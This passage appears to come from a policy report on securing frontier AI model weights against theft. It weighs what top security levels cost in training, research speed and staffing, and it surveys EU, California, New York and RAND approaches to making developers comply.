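Distributed training conflicts with the limit on outbound data. When two sites train one model together, they have to exchange updates, and a full set of updates is about as large as the model. A purely physical limit slows these updates as much as it slows theft, so a link that takes 200 days to leak 2 terabytes of weights would also take 200 days to carry one 2-terabyte update.

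Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange updates once a day on a storage drive. Sites that would otherwise exchange updates every ten seconds would go from 8,640 exchanges a day to one. Training might still work with a different method, but nobody has shown this for a frontier model. The simplest way to avoid exchanges between sites is to train at one very large site, but this makes that site a better target for sabotage.

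Researchers inside the enclaves would also lose interactive coding, where they change a few lines and see the result at once. If testing and signing took four hours, someone used to running twenty quick trials a day might manage two. To limit these delays, they could do as much work as possible in the wider network and bring only finished code into the enclave. This should suit experiments on new training methods better than interpretability research, which studies the inside of the model and so needs the weights.

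Repairs would also be slower. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at large AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly. Under the SL5 draft, a visiting technician without the highest clearance needs a continuous escort, and two fully cleared people have to be present. Twelve two-hour repairs a day would take 48 hours of cleared staff time, or six people on eight-hour shifts. A company that spends billions on chips can easily afford six salaries, but it may struggle to find enough people who pass the vetting.

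Protecting research ideas restricts people's lives more than protecting weights does. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five security levels to these ideas and identifies 44 ways to steal them. It describes what a company would need if it chose to protect a given insight from a given attacker. The lower levels mostly follow good business practice. At the top two, a company might need isolated offices, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication, with government support for some of these measures. Such restrictions might well lead engineers with other job offers to leave.

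Months of lead are a better unit than dollars for comparing the drawbacks of SL5 with its benefits. If SL5 slows research by 10%, a developer loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would reduce its lead by nine months, and SL5 cuts the thief's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3, the developer saves 4.5 months per attempt on average. It then breaks even at 1.2 ÷ 4.5 = 0.27 attempts a year, or about one every four years. If research slowed by 20%, it would break even at about one attempt every two years. A company with a model that automates research could reasonably expect attempts that often from several states. For an ordinary commercial model whose theft would reduce the developer's lead by two months, SL5 would break even only with more than one attempt a year, so a lower level is probably enough.

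### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary EU Code of Practice. A signatory must define a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders not working for a state and insiders. The Code lists measures for networks, stored weights, interfaces, insiders and testing, but signatories may substitute others that achieve the same objective. It exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

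The Code therefore combines prescribed measures with an outcome that the company chooses. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how a hypothetical developer might apply the Code. An earlier METR example set RAND's SL3 goals as the minimum. The Code sets no such minimum, although METR (2025) quotes the Code's demand for frameworks that go "beyond best practice". Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks and may publish summaries, so regulators can see more than the public. Signatories must also send the Office a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

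California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model above the law's computing threshold must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law does not prescribe particular security measures or require a company to pass a test. Companies may redact details to protect trade secrets or their own security if they describe the nature of the redactions and keep the full version.

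SB 53's incident-reporting rule has a serious gap for weight theft. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A state that copied a model and used it quietly for research would cause neither, so the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground. The rule therefore does little to show how often attacks occur. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

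*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that developers tell the government how they protect their weights and the integrity of training. The government would tighten the requirements as models become more capable, and its intelligence agencies would help companies reach SL4 and SL5. The reports would be confidential, so officials could compare companies without revealing their defences to attackers.

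### RAND's models of compliance

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven US security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It finds that a regime works less well if it lacks a capable lead institution, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, or penalties. It develops four options for AI from these cases.

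| Option | Requirements | Who checks | Mitch and colleagues' rating of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards that a government agency enforces | Prescribed measures, outcomes and risk estimates combined | Government inspectors and penetration testers | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Prescribed measures in tiers | Third-party assessor | Medium |
| Industry certification | Mostly prescribed measures, applied flexibly | Third-party auditor and an industry committee | Medium to low |
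| Self-regulation with government help | Each company's own choice | No common check | Low |

The burden on companies follows roughly the reverse order, with the government regime the heaviest. The ratings are the researchers' judgement of regimes that do not exist yet, but their order is convincing because a company can decline a voluntary scheme when its requirements become expensive. Only the first option is explicitly designed to protect against states.

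Prescribed measures are easy to check. An inspector can see whether a wall has gaps or whether two people signed a form, but a company can meet every requirement and still be vulnerable to a method the rules don't cover. Requiring a result and testing for it comes closer to what the public cares about, and it lets a company find a cheaper way to achieve that result. At SL3, a regulator could hire professionals with a budget similar to a criminal syndicate's to try to steal a dummy weights file. No regulator can stage a billion-dollar operation lasting several years, so at SL5 regulators would have to prescribe much of the design and rely on testing single stages of an attack.

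Inspectors need access to material that would help an attacker, such as network plans and the results of failed tests. Under RAND's certification model, outside auditors see this material, while the public sees a register of certified companies and is told when a company fails to comply. This protects the secrets but makes the auditor's independence very important, especially if the company pays for the audit and can choose another firm next year. Government testers have less reason to please the company, but its network plans could then also leak from the government.
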